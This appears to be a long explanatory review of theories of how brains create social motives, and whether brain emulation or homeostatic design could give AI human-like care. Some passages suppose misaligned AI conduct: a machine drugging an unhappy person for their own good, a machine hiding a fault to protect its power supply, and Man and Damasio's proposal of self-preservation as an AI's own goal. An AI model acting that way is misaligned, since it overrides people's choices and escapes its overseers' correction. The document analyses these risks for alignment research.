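Liking stands for what Byrnes calls the friend-versus-enemy parameter, which is positive for friends and negative for enemies. Importance is the brief burst of arousal that a person causes, which depends on how much seems to be at stake. Byrnes attributes it to the locus coeruleus, a group of about 30,000 neurons in the brainstem. With some invented numbers, the rule gives these results for Nora:

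| Whom Nora is thinking about | Liking | Importance | Apparent feeling | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, after failing his test | 1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | −0.54 |
| A neighbour, equally miserable | 1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.18 |
| A rival, equally miserable | −1 | 0.9 | −0.6 | +0.54 |
| Tom, once he has cheered up | 1 | 0.9 | +0.5 | +0.45 |

Nora finds Tom's misery unpleasant and his recovery pleasant, so she learns to cheer him up. She finds the same misery rewarding in a rival, because she dislikes the rival and this reverses her reaction.

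The multiplication is a simplification, since Byrnes expects behaviour to change abruptly when liking crosses zero. He imagines two groups of neurons, which he guesses are in the hypothalamus, that inhibit each other as the neurons for hunger and fullness do. Other circuits would set the balance between them. One might shift the assessment of someone towards "friend" when good things happen in their company, even if they only share their food.

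Byrnes calls his specific examples of social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he says in *Social drives 2* that, as far as he knows, nobody has yet found the friend and enemy neurons. If someone found them and saw both groups strongly active at the same instant in response to the same person, that would be strong evidence against his proposal.

Behaviour alone may not be able to refute the proposed circuit. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed out that soldiers sometimes feel compassion for a wounded enemy. Byrnes answered that liking can flip within a second or two as attention moves from one aspect of a person to another. The reader then suggested recording people's brow and cheek muscles while prompts alternately highlighted what was admirable and what was blameworthy about someone. Byrnes doubted that this or almost any other psychology experiment would settle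 much, because he could easily explain either result. Until someone can look for the neurons, the circuit has little support beyond its fit with everyday experience.

Another question is whether Nora cares about Tom or only wants to be rid of an unpleasant feeling. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, argues that concern for someone in need produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. Byrnes's circuit is compatible with this. Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that seems good in itself because it was active just before a reward. By this definition, Nora wants Tom to be happy for its own sake, even though she came to want it through a reward. However, she could also learn to leave the room through the same reward.

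### Wanting to be liked

Byrnes thinks the circuit also makes people want others to like them, with no additional wiring. When Tom looks Nora in the eye or says her name, her social attention reflex fires strongly, and Tom is almost certainly thinking about her. Many of the rewards she gets from his pleasure therefore come when he is also thinking about her. She learns to want him to be pleased while thinking about her, which amounts to wanting him to like her.

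Byrnes argues that even if a single circuit produces both compassion and the desire for approval, a person can have more of one than the other, depending on when the circuit fires. Someone who hardly reacts to people at the edge of their vision, but does react to eye contact, will mostly learn to want approval. He suggests that many autistic people show the opposite pattern because they find eye contact overwhelming and avoid it. He also predicts that thrill-seekers and others with low arousal will care more about status, relative to compassion, than other people do. This would be easy to check, but he hasn't checked it and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

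He also used to think that people want approval from those they like and admire. He now thinks that how much someone's approval matters depends on how much seems to be at stake, which would explain why the opinion of a boss one only mildly likes can matter so much. In June 2026 he added a note to *Valence series 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, one of his earlier accounts, advising people not to bother reading it.

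### Sympathy reward and approval reward

In November 2025, Byrnes divided the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, based on whether the other person is a friend and whether they are thinking about you.

| | They are not thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
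| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy and a wish for approval are hard to tell apart in adults, who often get credit for helping. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which infants' pupils shrank both when they helped someone and when they watched somebody else help. If the infants had mainly wanted credit, their pupils should have responded differently depending on who helped. The result suggests that sympathy is more than a wish for approval, although pupil size is only an indirect measure of what an infant wants.

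Sympathy reward can also lead to dehumanisation, because it makes a friend's suffering unpleasant, and there are easier ways to stop the unpleasantness than helping. People can think about something else, decide that the friend is doing fine, or come to see the friend as unimportant or as an enemy. They can also pay attention to the friend without seeing a person at all, for example by concentrating on a deformity instead of a face, so that the social attention reflex never fires. Byrnes's account fits Fiske's claim in *From Dehumanization and Objectification, to Rehumanization* (2009) that to empathise with someone, people must first categorise them as human and assume they have a mind. Byrnes adds a motive for failing to do so.

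He thinks the real puzzle is why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. His answer is partly approval reward, since people enjoy imagining that others admire their compassion. Anxiety can also force a person's attention back to the problem, and love probably has its own circuits. If approval reward explains much of this attention, then compassion depends partly on living among people who admire it, and a machine with only sympathy reward might learn to direct its attention away from suffering.

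Such a machine could also help people in ways they would hate. Byrnes says sympathy reward gives us some motivation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy person's drink. Approval reward usually prevents this, because the person would be furious.

But approval reward has its own bad effects. It makes people want to be helpful and honest when their friends admire those traits, but it also makes them seek status, flatter important people and take credit they don't deserve. What earns status can be almost arbitrary. Thirteen-year-olds copy the fashions of seventeen-year-olds and ignore those of forty-year-olds, whose opinions don't seem to matter to them. Imagined approval is rewarding too. Byrnes guesses that some people imagine how they look to others 10,000 times a day and get a little reward each time, and he thinks this is often what pride is.

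A reader accepted that approval reward could explain why people follow norms but doubted that it could explain why they began to punish those who break them. The reader argued that punishing a liar earns approval only if people already see punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Byrnes replied that punishment could start for other reasons. If Beth campaigns for sushi when Alice wants pizza, Alice may come to see her as an enemy and get angry. Everyone then learns that anger shows what a person cares about, and people can start showing anger to win approval. The reader found this plausible but said Byrnes still had to explain how liking changes, which is the least detailed part of his circuit.

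Byrnes also uses the circuit to explain sociopathy. If a person has very low arousal, importance is always close to zero, so sympathy and approval reward are both weak while hunger and other drives stay normal. One reader of *Social drives 2* reported almost no concern for others but great sensitivity to their opinions, which doesn't fit this pattern. Byrnes suggested that the reader might have concern for others without noticing it, or might have learned long ago to avoid it because it hurt. He described all this as speculation.

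A designer could try to keep the good half of the circuit, without the spite, by fixing liking at a positive value. But Byrnes thinks the machine might then fail to recognise spite in people, because the assessors it used to read their feelings would have learned from its own. He thinks designers may have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

### Whether a learner would unlearn its concern

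Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that empathy needs no special circuit. Byrnes's reply, *Against empathy-by-default*, quotes him at length. Millidge reasons that the cortex represents "I am eating" and "someone else is eating" in similar ways, because the action is the same. The brain also has to learn which of its representations predict reward, and it must generalise because it can't try everything. Once it has learned to predict reward from its own eating, it will therefore predict some reward when someone else eats. Millidge thinks evolution has often reduced this natural empathy, for example towards rivals. Self-other overlap training, a method for making artificial agents more considerate, rests on a related idea.

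Byrnes agrees that the spillover happens but thinks it disappears almost immediately. A child who likes tofu might expect to like feta because they look similar, but will find out at the first bite whether they do. Similarly, someone else's lunch never fills you up, so your brain soon learns to distinguish it from your own.

A small calculation shows how this could happen to Nora. Let her predicted displeasure be

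P = a·S + b·O

S is 1 whenever she thinks about distress, whoever is feeling it, and O is 1 only when the distress is someone else's. She has learned a = 1 and b = 0 from her own experience, so she predicts a displeasure of 1 when Tom is distressed. But nothing hurts her, so the true value is 0 and the error is −1. This error lowers both a and b, and her own later distress pushes a back up. They settle at a = 1 and b = −1. She then correctly predicts 1 for her own distress and 0 for Tom's, so she no longer feels anything for Tom.

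This is as much a problem for Byrnes's thought assessors as for Millidge's theory, which is why Byrnes needs attention to control learning. If the assessor doesn't learn while Nora is thinking about Tom's feelings, b stays at 0. Nora's brain also learns the value of situations and plans. To protect that learning, Byrnes has the circuit issue real negative reward when Tom seems miserable, so there is no error to correct. Fear of spiders works the same way. If only the sight of a spider were punishing, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. But knowing the spider is there stays unpleasant even with their eyes closed, because the thought itself triggers a real reaction.

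Another reader suggested that a brain seeking reward might unlearn the previous step and stop inferring from the evidence that a friend was in pain. Byrnes answered that the brain learns its beliefs by predicting what will happen, not by choosing whichever beliefs feel best. Reward can steer Nora's attention away from Tom, but it can't easily erase what she knows about failed driving tests. This is a good answer about beliefs, but the control of learning is less well supported, because Byrnes inferred it from what his theory requires. Without that control, his account has the same problem as Millidge's.

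Learned concern might also persist without a special circuit. A young animal that depends on its family does better when the family does well, so it could learn to value their welfare. Byrnes doesn't think this would last into adulthood. He points out that children learn they mustn't drive, then readily drop the rule once they are old enough.

USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, describes an experiment in which participants came to care more about someone after researchers linked that person's joy to rewards for the participants. The effect lasted after the rewards stopped. This seems to conflict with the idea that learned concern vanishes as soon as it is no longer rewarded. But the rewards might instead have made the person seem more like a friend, which is how Byrnes thinks liking changes. The study shows that experience can shape whom people care about, which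 is consistent with either theory.

### Parental care and Hinton's proposal

Other accounts start from the care of offspring. Mammals have to feed and protect their young, so they need some innate response to them. Many psychologists think concern for other people grew out of this response. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, applied this idea to AI at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said that a mother and her baby are the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, and that developers should try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. He also said he didn't know how to do this technically.

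Parental care could rely on a simpler mechanism than Byrnes's circuit. A baby's cry is a distinctive sound that an innate detector could recognise, so a parent could find it unpleasant without working out what the baby feels. Similar shortcuts may explain some kindness in other animals. Byrnes suggests that rats might help one another simply because they find happy squeaks rewarding.

The symbol grounding problem also arises when a parent has to recognise whom to care for, and young geese face it when they have to recognise their mother. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, they become attached to a conspicuous object nearby and then follow it. The object is nearly always their mother, but it can be something else, such as a boot. Byrnes proposes that a thought assessor learns what "mother" looks like during those hours and never changes afterwards. Engineers could copy this by showing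 a machine many people early in its training and then preventing further changes to what it had learned, but this would also make its mistakes permanent.

Hinton's comparison also leaves open what a caring machine would do when people disagreed with it. Good parents often overrule small children to protect them, and most adults would not want a machine to treat them that way. Parents also favour their own children over other people's, so developers would have to specify whom the machine should treat as its own children.

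## The case for copying a brain in detail

Copying a brain would not require working out how a brainstem makes friendship rewarding. A complete copy of Nora's brain would already contain her concept of Tom, whatever connects that concept to her feelings, and whatever makes his misery unpleasant to her. The copy would care about him for the same reasons she does, even if nobody knew those reasons.

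The argument for emulation as a route to safe AI goes roughly like this:

1. What people want depends on physical processes in their brains, together with their bodies and surroundings.
2. There is some level of description at which a model of those processes will behave as the brain would.
3. A sufficiently accurate model at that level will therefore have the person's motives, including any that science has not yet identified.

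If this is right, developers can look for a kind person to copy instead of writing a reward function for kindness, and people already have some experience finding kind people. Although the copy would still face situations that have never tested anyone's kindness, such as running at several times human speed alongside a thousand duplicates of itself, developers would at least be starting with familiar human motives.

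Byrnes doubts that this can work, but he would like it to. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he imagines an unreadable program that perfectly simulates one smart, kind adult and breaks if anyone tries to alter it. Developers could run many copies of this person at high speed and let them take their time making other AI systems safe.

Byrnes quotes a passage from the book *Age of Em* in which the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect that copying a brain would succeed. Evolution shaped the brain to process signals reliably, so the parts of a cell that carry signals should be fairly isolated from everything else inside it. Engineers have already made artificial ears and eyes on this basis. If they can reproduce the signal processing of each brain cell, they can reproduce the whole brain's, because it is just the sum of what the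 cells do to process signals.

### Emulation and simulation

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as a brain from the same inputs and starting conditions, however it arrives at them. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

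Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

The same problem applies to motives. Suppose Nora's diary records that she visited a lonely neighbour every week. She may have gone because she felt sorry for him, or because her friends admired her for it. A model trained on the diary could learn either motive, and the difference would appear only when nobody was there to admire the visit. An emulation of Nora's brain would have whichever motive she had.

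The distinction comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). They require an emulation to stay within the range of what the original might have done given the same noise, but not to make exactly the same choices, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic. They also distinguish an emulation of a generic human brain from one of a particular person. The generic emulation would have the drives that humans share, but developers could not choose it for its good character.

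### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom assume in their roadmap that a brain can be emulated without anyone understanding the whole of it. It would be enough to have a database of the brain's parts and to know the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This works only if there is scale separation, meaning that events at one scale can be predicted without tracking everything at smaller scales. Lasers have this property, since physicists can model a beam without following each atom, but turbulent fluids don't. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation would be infeasible if the brain were like turbulence in this respect. They also list eleven levels at which the cut-off for necessary detail might lie.

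| Level | What the model represents | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | No estimate |
| 2. Brain regions | Regions and the connections between them | No estimate |
| 3. Neuron populations | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| 4. Spiking network | Individual neurons, their firing, and changing synapses | 10¹⁸ |
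| 5. Electrophysiology | Also ion channels, voltages and modulation within parts of each neuron | 10²² |
| 6. Metabolome | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites | 10²⁵ |
| 7. Proteome | Also concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | 10²⁶ |
| 8. Protein complexes | Also the states of groups of joined proteins | 10²⁷ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Also where those groups are in the cell | 10³⁰ |
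| 10. Single molecules | Also the position and random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | No estimate |

Each estimate multiplies the number of parts in the model by the operations needed to update each part and the number of updates per second. At level 3, for example, 10¹³ connections × 1 operation × 100 updates per second gives 10¹⁵ operations per second. The figures are very rough (the roadmap's own inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹), but this hardly matters because the differences between levels are so large. Level 6 requires about ten million times as much computation as level 4.

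Sandberg and Bostrom don't say what each level would do to a person's motives, but we can infer some of the effects from hunger and attachment. At levels 1 and 2, a programmer could include a module for hunger but would have to decide what it did, which gives up the main attraction of copying. At level 3, the average activity of the AgRP neurons could rise when the body needs food. Level 3 would preserve attachment less well, because averaging over a group of neurons could blur the details that distinguish Tom from everyone else Nora knows.

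Level 4 keeps those details but has no chemistry, so ghrelin, leptin and neuropeptides such as oxytocin would be missing unless somebody added their effects separately. Level 5 can represent how such a chemical has changed a neuron, but not how the chemical builds up and spreads. Level 6 could track its concentration. But if becoming attached to someone changes which genes a neuron expresses, only a model at level 7 or beyond would represent that change directly.

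Participants in an informal poll at the workshop generally favoured levels 4 to 6, though two hoped that a coarser level would be enough and two thought that levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The roadmap also suggests that a simulated body could supply hunger signals using simple models of nutrients and hormones. So an emulation of Nora might not need ghrelin molecules, but its hypothalamus would still need some signal for hunger.

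### What the 2025 report found

Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues describe the question of which biological details are necessary as central and unresolved. Experts disagree about whether copying neurons is enough or whether a model has to include individual molecules and their shapes.

On its website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the same team gives minimum requirements for calling a model an emulation. The model must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, use an accurate map of their synapses, and distinguish different types of cell. It must also run at the timescale of neural firing and treat each neuron as at least a point that adds up its inputs. This is close to the roadmap's level 4. The list leaves out plasticity, by which experience changes synapses, and neuromodulation. A model could therefore qualify as a minimal emulation of Nora even if it could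 never make a new friend or get hungrier during the day. The team claims only that anything less shouldn't count as an emulation, not that a minimal emulation would be faithful.

Progress since 2008 has been uneven. The cost of mapping one neuron and its connections has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Researchers have complete connectomes for worms and fruit flies, but the largest detailed maps of mouse and human brain cover about a cubic millimetre each. Recording what neurons do is harder. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once precisely enough to see each one fire, and sensors exist for only a small fraction of the brain's chemical signals. Most models leave out neuromodulation.

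Computing power is less of an obstacle than it was. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second, and say that memory and the connections between processors are now tighter limits than processing speed. The main shortage is data. A connectome doesn't show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs, and researchers rarely have both a wiring map and recordings from the same animal. They therefore recommend collecting as much detail as possible from worms, flies and zebrafish larvae, then finding out which details can be left out of a model.

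### Whether anyone can copy what they don't understand

Byrnes thinks that copying a brain without understanding it will fail because the people doing it won't know what to measure or how to fix a copy that goes wrong. He expects a working copy to resemble an unusually complicated piece of machine learning software, with labelled parts such as "value function", into which engineers load one person's memories and desires. He doesn't expect a vast list of neurons, each with a code for its properties and connections, to work.

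His first example concerns breastfeeding. While a baby suckles, oxytocin neurons in the mother's hypothalamus fire together every few minutes, releasing a pulse of the hormone that makes the milk flow. Anyone who understands the purpose can describe this in a sentence and write a program that does the same, but explaining it from the properties of the neurons took researchers decades. The cells coordinate partly by releasing chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. These chemicals spread through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing synapses, so a model that assumed ordinary synapses would have missed the mechanism.

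Another example is the aversion that animals develop to a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it. A new taste starts two chemical processes in neurons of the insular cortex, one of which winds down after about three hours and the other after about eight. A researcher who assumed that a neuron's behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would not be able to make sense of the data. Byrnes admits that an emulation could manage without taste aversion, but he suspects there are many similar cases.

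He also points to the few dozen neurons that control a lobster's stomach. Researchers have long known their wiring but still can't fully explain how they work. Some neurons store information by changing which genes they express. Many receptors set off chains of chemical reactions that can alter almost anything about a cell, over almost any length of time. If a copy behaves oddly, any of these mechanisms could be responsible, and an engineer who doesn't know what a part is for has little idea where to look.

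These examples are more worrying for copying motives than for copying intelligence. The oxytocin neurons are in the hypothalamus, where Byrnes locates many innate drives, and taste aversion is a change in what an animal wants. Hanson's artificial ear is an easier case because its designers knew what signals a working ear should send, while nobody knows what signals the circuits behind compassion should send.

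Researchers did eventually build a bottom-up model of the neurons in the breastfeeding example, in 2008, so the example doesn't show that copying is impossible. And the roadmap says that emulation will require some understanding, to recognise which data are relevant and to test the results. The two sides therefore disagree about how much understanding is necessary, and Byrnes's examples suggest that the roadmap underestimates it.

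### Fast thoughts and slow motives

David Dalrymple, a researcher better known as Davidad, is much more hopeful. He has proposed a plan that he thinks might produce human emulations before 2040 if funding were unlimited. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a written discussion of the plan, sets out an argument for ignoring most of the molecules in the brain. People react quickly, so individual neurons must respond even faster, which leaves no time for chemicals to travel further than the tiny gap at a synapse. All other signalling must be electrical, and electrical differences arise across cell membranes. On this argument, thinking must depend on synapses and membranes, so a copy can leave out gene regulation and much else.

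Davidad thinks people often take this argument too far by assuming that the shapes of neurons are enough. Membranes contain many kinds of protein that determine how a neuron responds, and he guesses that a scan would need to distinguish at least dozens of them. He put the chance that this would block the project at about 70%, and the chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would block it at about 30%.

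The argument from speed is reasonable for recognising a face or answering a question, but much weaker for motives, because many of them change slowly. The hunger hormone ghrelin, for example, rises and falls over hours. Nora can decide in a second to comfort Tom, but her fondness for him took years to develop, and the processes that sustain it could be far too slow to take part in the decision.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on AI strategy, separates the rules by which neurons pass signals from the rules by which they change. The signaling rules seem fairly robust, since people can lose a lot of brain tissue and still think and speak. The rules for change look more fragile, since antidepressants alter emotional processing and a small difference in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. Most existing models leave out the rules for change,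 so they cannot learn, and at best they would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. According to the memo, a copy that learned by slightly wrong rules would probably drift away from the original, with changes in emotion and personality like those a person might have under long-term medication.

A toy calculation shows how this could happen. Let L be Nora's liking for Tom. Each day it fades by a fraction k, and his company adds a small amount m:

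new L = (1 − k)·L + m

If k and m are both 0.01 and L starts at 1, L stays at 1. Now suppose the copy gets everything right except that k is 0.02. After one day its liking for Tom is 0.99, and no test would pick up the difference. It falls to about 0.77 after 30 days and eventually settles at 0.5, so one small error has removed half of a motive the copy originally shared with Nora.

### Testing a copy

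Davidad proposes practising on organoids, small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory, to address the problem of debugging. Researchers could record an organoid's activity, slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan produces the same activity. They could repeat this many times, correcting their methods each time. This would help them model the basic properties of neurons. But a participant in the discussion observed that an organoid doesn't do anything, so there is no behaviour to compare.

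Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose choosing the level of detail by testing how the copy behaves. They assume that emulation will be possible and ask how good a copy should be. Each choice involves a tradeoff. Halving the time between updates roughly doubles the computation, and more thorough reconstruction catches more synapses, whose loss might erase memories. They would measure fidelity by comparing the copy's behaviour with the original's on a wide range of tests, then look for the design that scores best within a budget.

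This approach is more practical than arguing about levels, but it protects only what the tests measure. Suppose a developer averages 20 tests, 19 of skill and one of concern for others. A copy with full marks for skill and none for concern still scores 95%. If leaving out neuropeptides would save a lot of money and affect only the last test, a developer on a tight budget might well do it. Tests of motivation would also have to continue for months to catch slow drift, and the copy couldn't be compared with the living person during that time, because current scanning methods destroy the brain. Researchers would have to record beforehand how that person behaved when kindness required sacrifice or when nobody was watching.

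In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that optimism about emulation depends on computationalism, the view that minds are a kind of computation, and on progress in connectomics. He doesn't think these make emulation any more promising than other speculative routes to superintelligence. He also gives some reasons to favour a theory that consciousness is a biological phenomenon. If that theory is right, a copy of Nora might comfort Tom without feeling anything for him.

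For safety, a copy's behaviour may matter more than its feelings. Sandberg and Bostrom treat conscious experience as a separate and harder criterion, and say that the behavioural criteria don't need strong metaphysical assumptions. If feelings affect behaviour, a copy without them should eventually act differently from the original. If they don't, a copy without them would be just as helpful, although saying that it cared would be misleading.

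### A copy that learns but does not care

An incomplete copy could be worse than none, because engineers might reproduce enough of Byrnes's learning subsystem to make a capable agent before they can reproduce the drives that make people care about one another.

There are reasons to expect this order. The cortex seems to repeat similar circuits, so understanding one small piece could help with the rest. The hypothalamus has many small groups of cells with different jobs, and biologists have to study them more or less one at a time. The largest detailed maps of both mouse and human brain come from the cortex. Developers also notice at once when a machine fails to learn, while a lack of concern for others might not show until much later.

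Understanding the brain well enough to copy it would add to the danger. Byrnes expects that if researchers published a readable emulation, people would soon try giving it ten times as many cortical neurons, or replacing its innate drives with a drive to raise a company's share price. He thinks at most a couple of years would pass between the first human emulations and brain-like AI that was not a copy of anyone.

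Some people hope to avoid the biology by using machine learning to fill in what scans can't supply. A reader of Byrnes's post suggested surrounding a real mouse with cameras and sensors, then training a network to make a digital mouse behave the same way. But by the 2025 report's definition, the result would be a simulation, with the same weakness as the diary. The more a copy relies on this kind of training, the weaker the case that it wants things for the same reasons as the original.

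### Whether emulation research makes AI safer

Critics have recently argued that research on emulation does more harm than good by default. Science usually advances in small steps, so researchers will be able to emulate parts of a human brain long before the whole. AI companies could take those parts, train them further and use them to build more capable systems. The benefits of a trustworthy human copy arrive only at the end, and most projects will stop before then. Working in secret would not help much, because a project this large would probably leak.

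Defenders reply that researchers would begin with flies and mice, where they can check their progress and where a working copy would not be dangerous. They add that AI companies are advancing quickly anyway. Neither reply fully answers the critics, who worry about what others might do with a copied mouse brain. For example, a company could enlarge its cortex and train it on other tasks. But the harm depends on brains using helpful techniques that AI developers haven't already found by other means, and nobody knows how many there are.

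The 2026 memo suggests that the dispute may not matter much. It puts human emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest, and says that such forecasts usually mean running a brain for a few seconds. Each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Even a perfect copy of a wise person would be little use during the development of powerful AI if it arrived afterwards, or if it cost far more than the systems it was supposed to supervise.

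Byrnes makes an exception for connectomics. He wants a human connectome whether or not anyone builds an emulation, and both sides of the argument about understanding agree that it is the first step. Researchers would probably learn more from a complete map about the hypothalamus and brainstem than about the cortex, whose repeated circuits they can already study in small samples. The map might show, for instance, which cells receive signals from both the face and voice detectors in Byrnes's account of social instincts. Critics are less sure, because a map of the whole brain includes the cortex and would make partial copies easier to build. Mapping the hypothalamus and brainstem first would reduce this risk while keeping much of the benefit.

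### A mixed strategy

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) recommends working at several levels of detail at once. Its roadmap includes detailed biophysical models of brains, virtual animals with simulated bodies, AI systems trained partly on brain recordings, and designs based on human cognition. Most of these projects could be useful even if nobody ever emulates a person.

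One of their proposals is to infer the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning reduces. A reward function with its sign reversed can serve as a loss function, so this overlaps with Byrnes's search for the sources of reward. One method is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network's activity best matches the brain's. Another is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an animal's choices to the rewards that would explain them.

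Working backwards from choices has the same problem as Nora's diary, because several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If Nora visits her neighbour every week and everybody knows about it, she could be acting from sympathy or from a wish for approval. Researchers could distinguish these motives by watching what she does when nobody will find out, or by looking for the circuits that produce each reward. Brain data can rule out explanations that behaviour alone leaves open, even without a complete copy of anyone's brain.

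## The case that motivation depends on a living body

A copy of Nora's brain would need a body, or a simulation of one, before it could get hungry. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think all motivation depends on a body in this way. An animal has to keep its temperature, energy and chemistry within narrow limits or it dies. In their view, food, warmth and company matter to the animal because they help it stay within those limits. Nothing that happens in a game threatens a chess program, so on this view winning matters only to the people who use it.

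In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) start from the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and ask whose goals these are. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as a goal of its own. In animals with minds, they say, feelings express the state of life in the body and help regulate behaviour. They hope to give machines an equivalent, partly by building them from soft materials. *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, in Science News, gives the example of a robot that senses a cut in its skin and starts repairing it. A metal robot whose owners keep it charged and at the right temperature doesn't need this sense.

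### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong version of this view is that only living matter can have real motives, so a digital computer could at best imitate them. If that is right, metabolism is part of motivation, and a machine that really wants things would need it. The weak version is that to have motives, an agent needs some variables that it must keep within bounds, whatever it is made of. If only this version is right, a designer has to reproduce bodily regulation but can ignore the chemistry.

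*Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), by the neuroscientist Anil Seth, offers the best material for the strong version, although its subject is consciousness. Seth points out that living cells continually rebuild their own materials and boundaries, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. Even a neuron's firing may serve partly to protect the cell from damaging chemicals, which makes it hard to separate the brain's signals from the work of staying alive. Seth also says an organism's goals typically come from within, while people impose goals on AI systems.

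These observations don't establish the strong claim about motives, and Seth doesn't say they do. He says his positive arguments apply specifically to consciousness, and he grants that a robot with real needs for energy and repair could have a genuine, non-biological kind of homeostasis. The contrast between inner and imposed goals is also less sharp than it sounds, because Nora's hunger is her own even though evolution made food rewarding to her without her choosing it.

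Other researchers have questioned parts of Seth's argument that would also matter for motivation. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes a biological account of consciousness but thinks Seth relies too heavily on predictive processing, the theory that brains work by reducing errors in their predictions. Seth uses that theory to explain bodily regulation as well as perception. For example, he thinks the brain in effect predicts a healthy temperature and then acts to make the prediction come true.

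Damasio's position seems closer to the weak version. He told Science News (*‘Feeling & Knowing’ explores the origin and evolution of consciousness*) that a computer would be on the way to having feelings if it could regulate itself and sense deviations. But regulation alone is not enough for wanting. *Homeostasis as a foundation for adaptive and emotional artificial intelligence* describes the homeostat, a device the cyberneticist William Ross Ashby used in the late 1940s to show that a machine could keep itself stable by adjusting its own settings. Few people would say that the homeostat wanted anything, because it had no learned values and made no plans.

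The weak version usually matters more for safety. If a machine hides a fault to protect its electricity supply, its customers suffer whether or not its motive was real in the strong sense.

### Reward as the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn the weak version into mathematics. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward r as given. Keramati and Gutkin calculate it from the state of the body, building on the psychologist Clark Hull's theory that animals find an outcome rewarding when it reduces a need. They define the drive, D, as the distance between the body's current state and its ideal state:

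D = (|h1* − h1|ⁿ + |h2* − h2|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here h1 is the current level of one bodily variable, such as glucose, and h1* is its set point, the level the body tries to maintain. The second term does the same for another variable, such as water. The numbers n and m control how quickly the drive grows as the body moves away from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

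r = D(before) − D(after)

With a single variable, n = 2 and m = 1, the drive is just the squared distance from the set point. If the set point is 10 and each unit of food raises the level by 1, the rewards are as follows:

| Level before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward for one unit of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

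An agent with a fixed reward of 5 for each unit of food would always have a reason to keep eating. This agent stops at 10, because another unit would take it past its set point. The value of the same food depends on the agent's state, as it did for the mice whose AgRP neurons researchers switched on.

The model also explains how needs compete. If the agent's energy is at 6 and its water is at 9, with a set point of 10 for both, a unit of food is worth 7 and a unit of water is worth 1, so it eats first. After three units of food, the two are worth the same. In real animals, a severe need can also make other rewards less attractive. Keramati and Gutkin note, for example, that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. To get this effect, n has to be larger than m, and m larger than 1. With n = 4 and m = 2, when energy is at 6, a unit of food is still worth 7 if water is at its set point. Its value falls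 to about 4.3 if water is also at 6, and to about 2.3 if water is at 4.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted drive. This result depends on discounting, because without it the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. Our agent at level 6 would then get a total of 16 whether it ate until it was full or first starved itself down to level 2, because eating would win back the 48 points it lost by starving. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, eating at once is worth about 14.7 and starving first is worth about −6.4.

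Animals also act before a need arises, which Hull's theory could not explain. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol after a cue. Their temperature dropped on the first day, but the drop disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the cue came without the injection, and their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response because warming up in advance kept it closer to its set point later.

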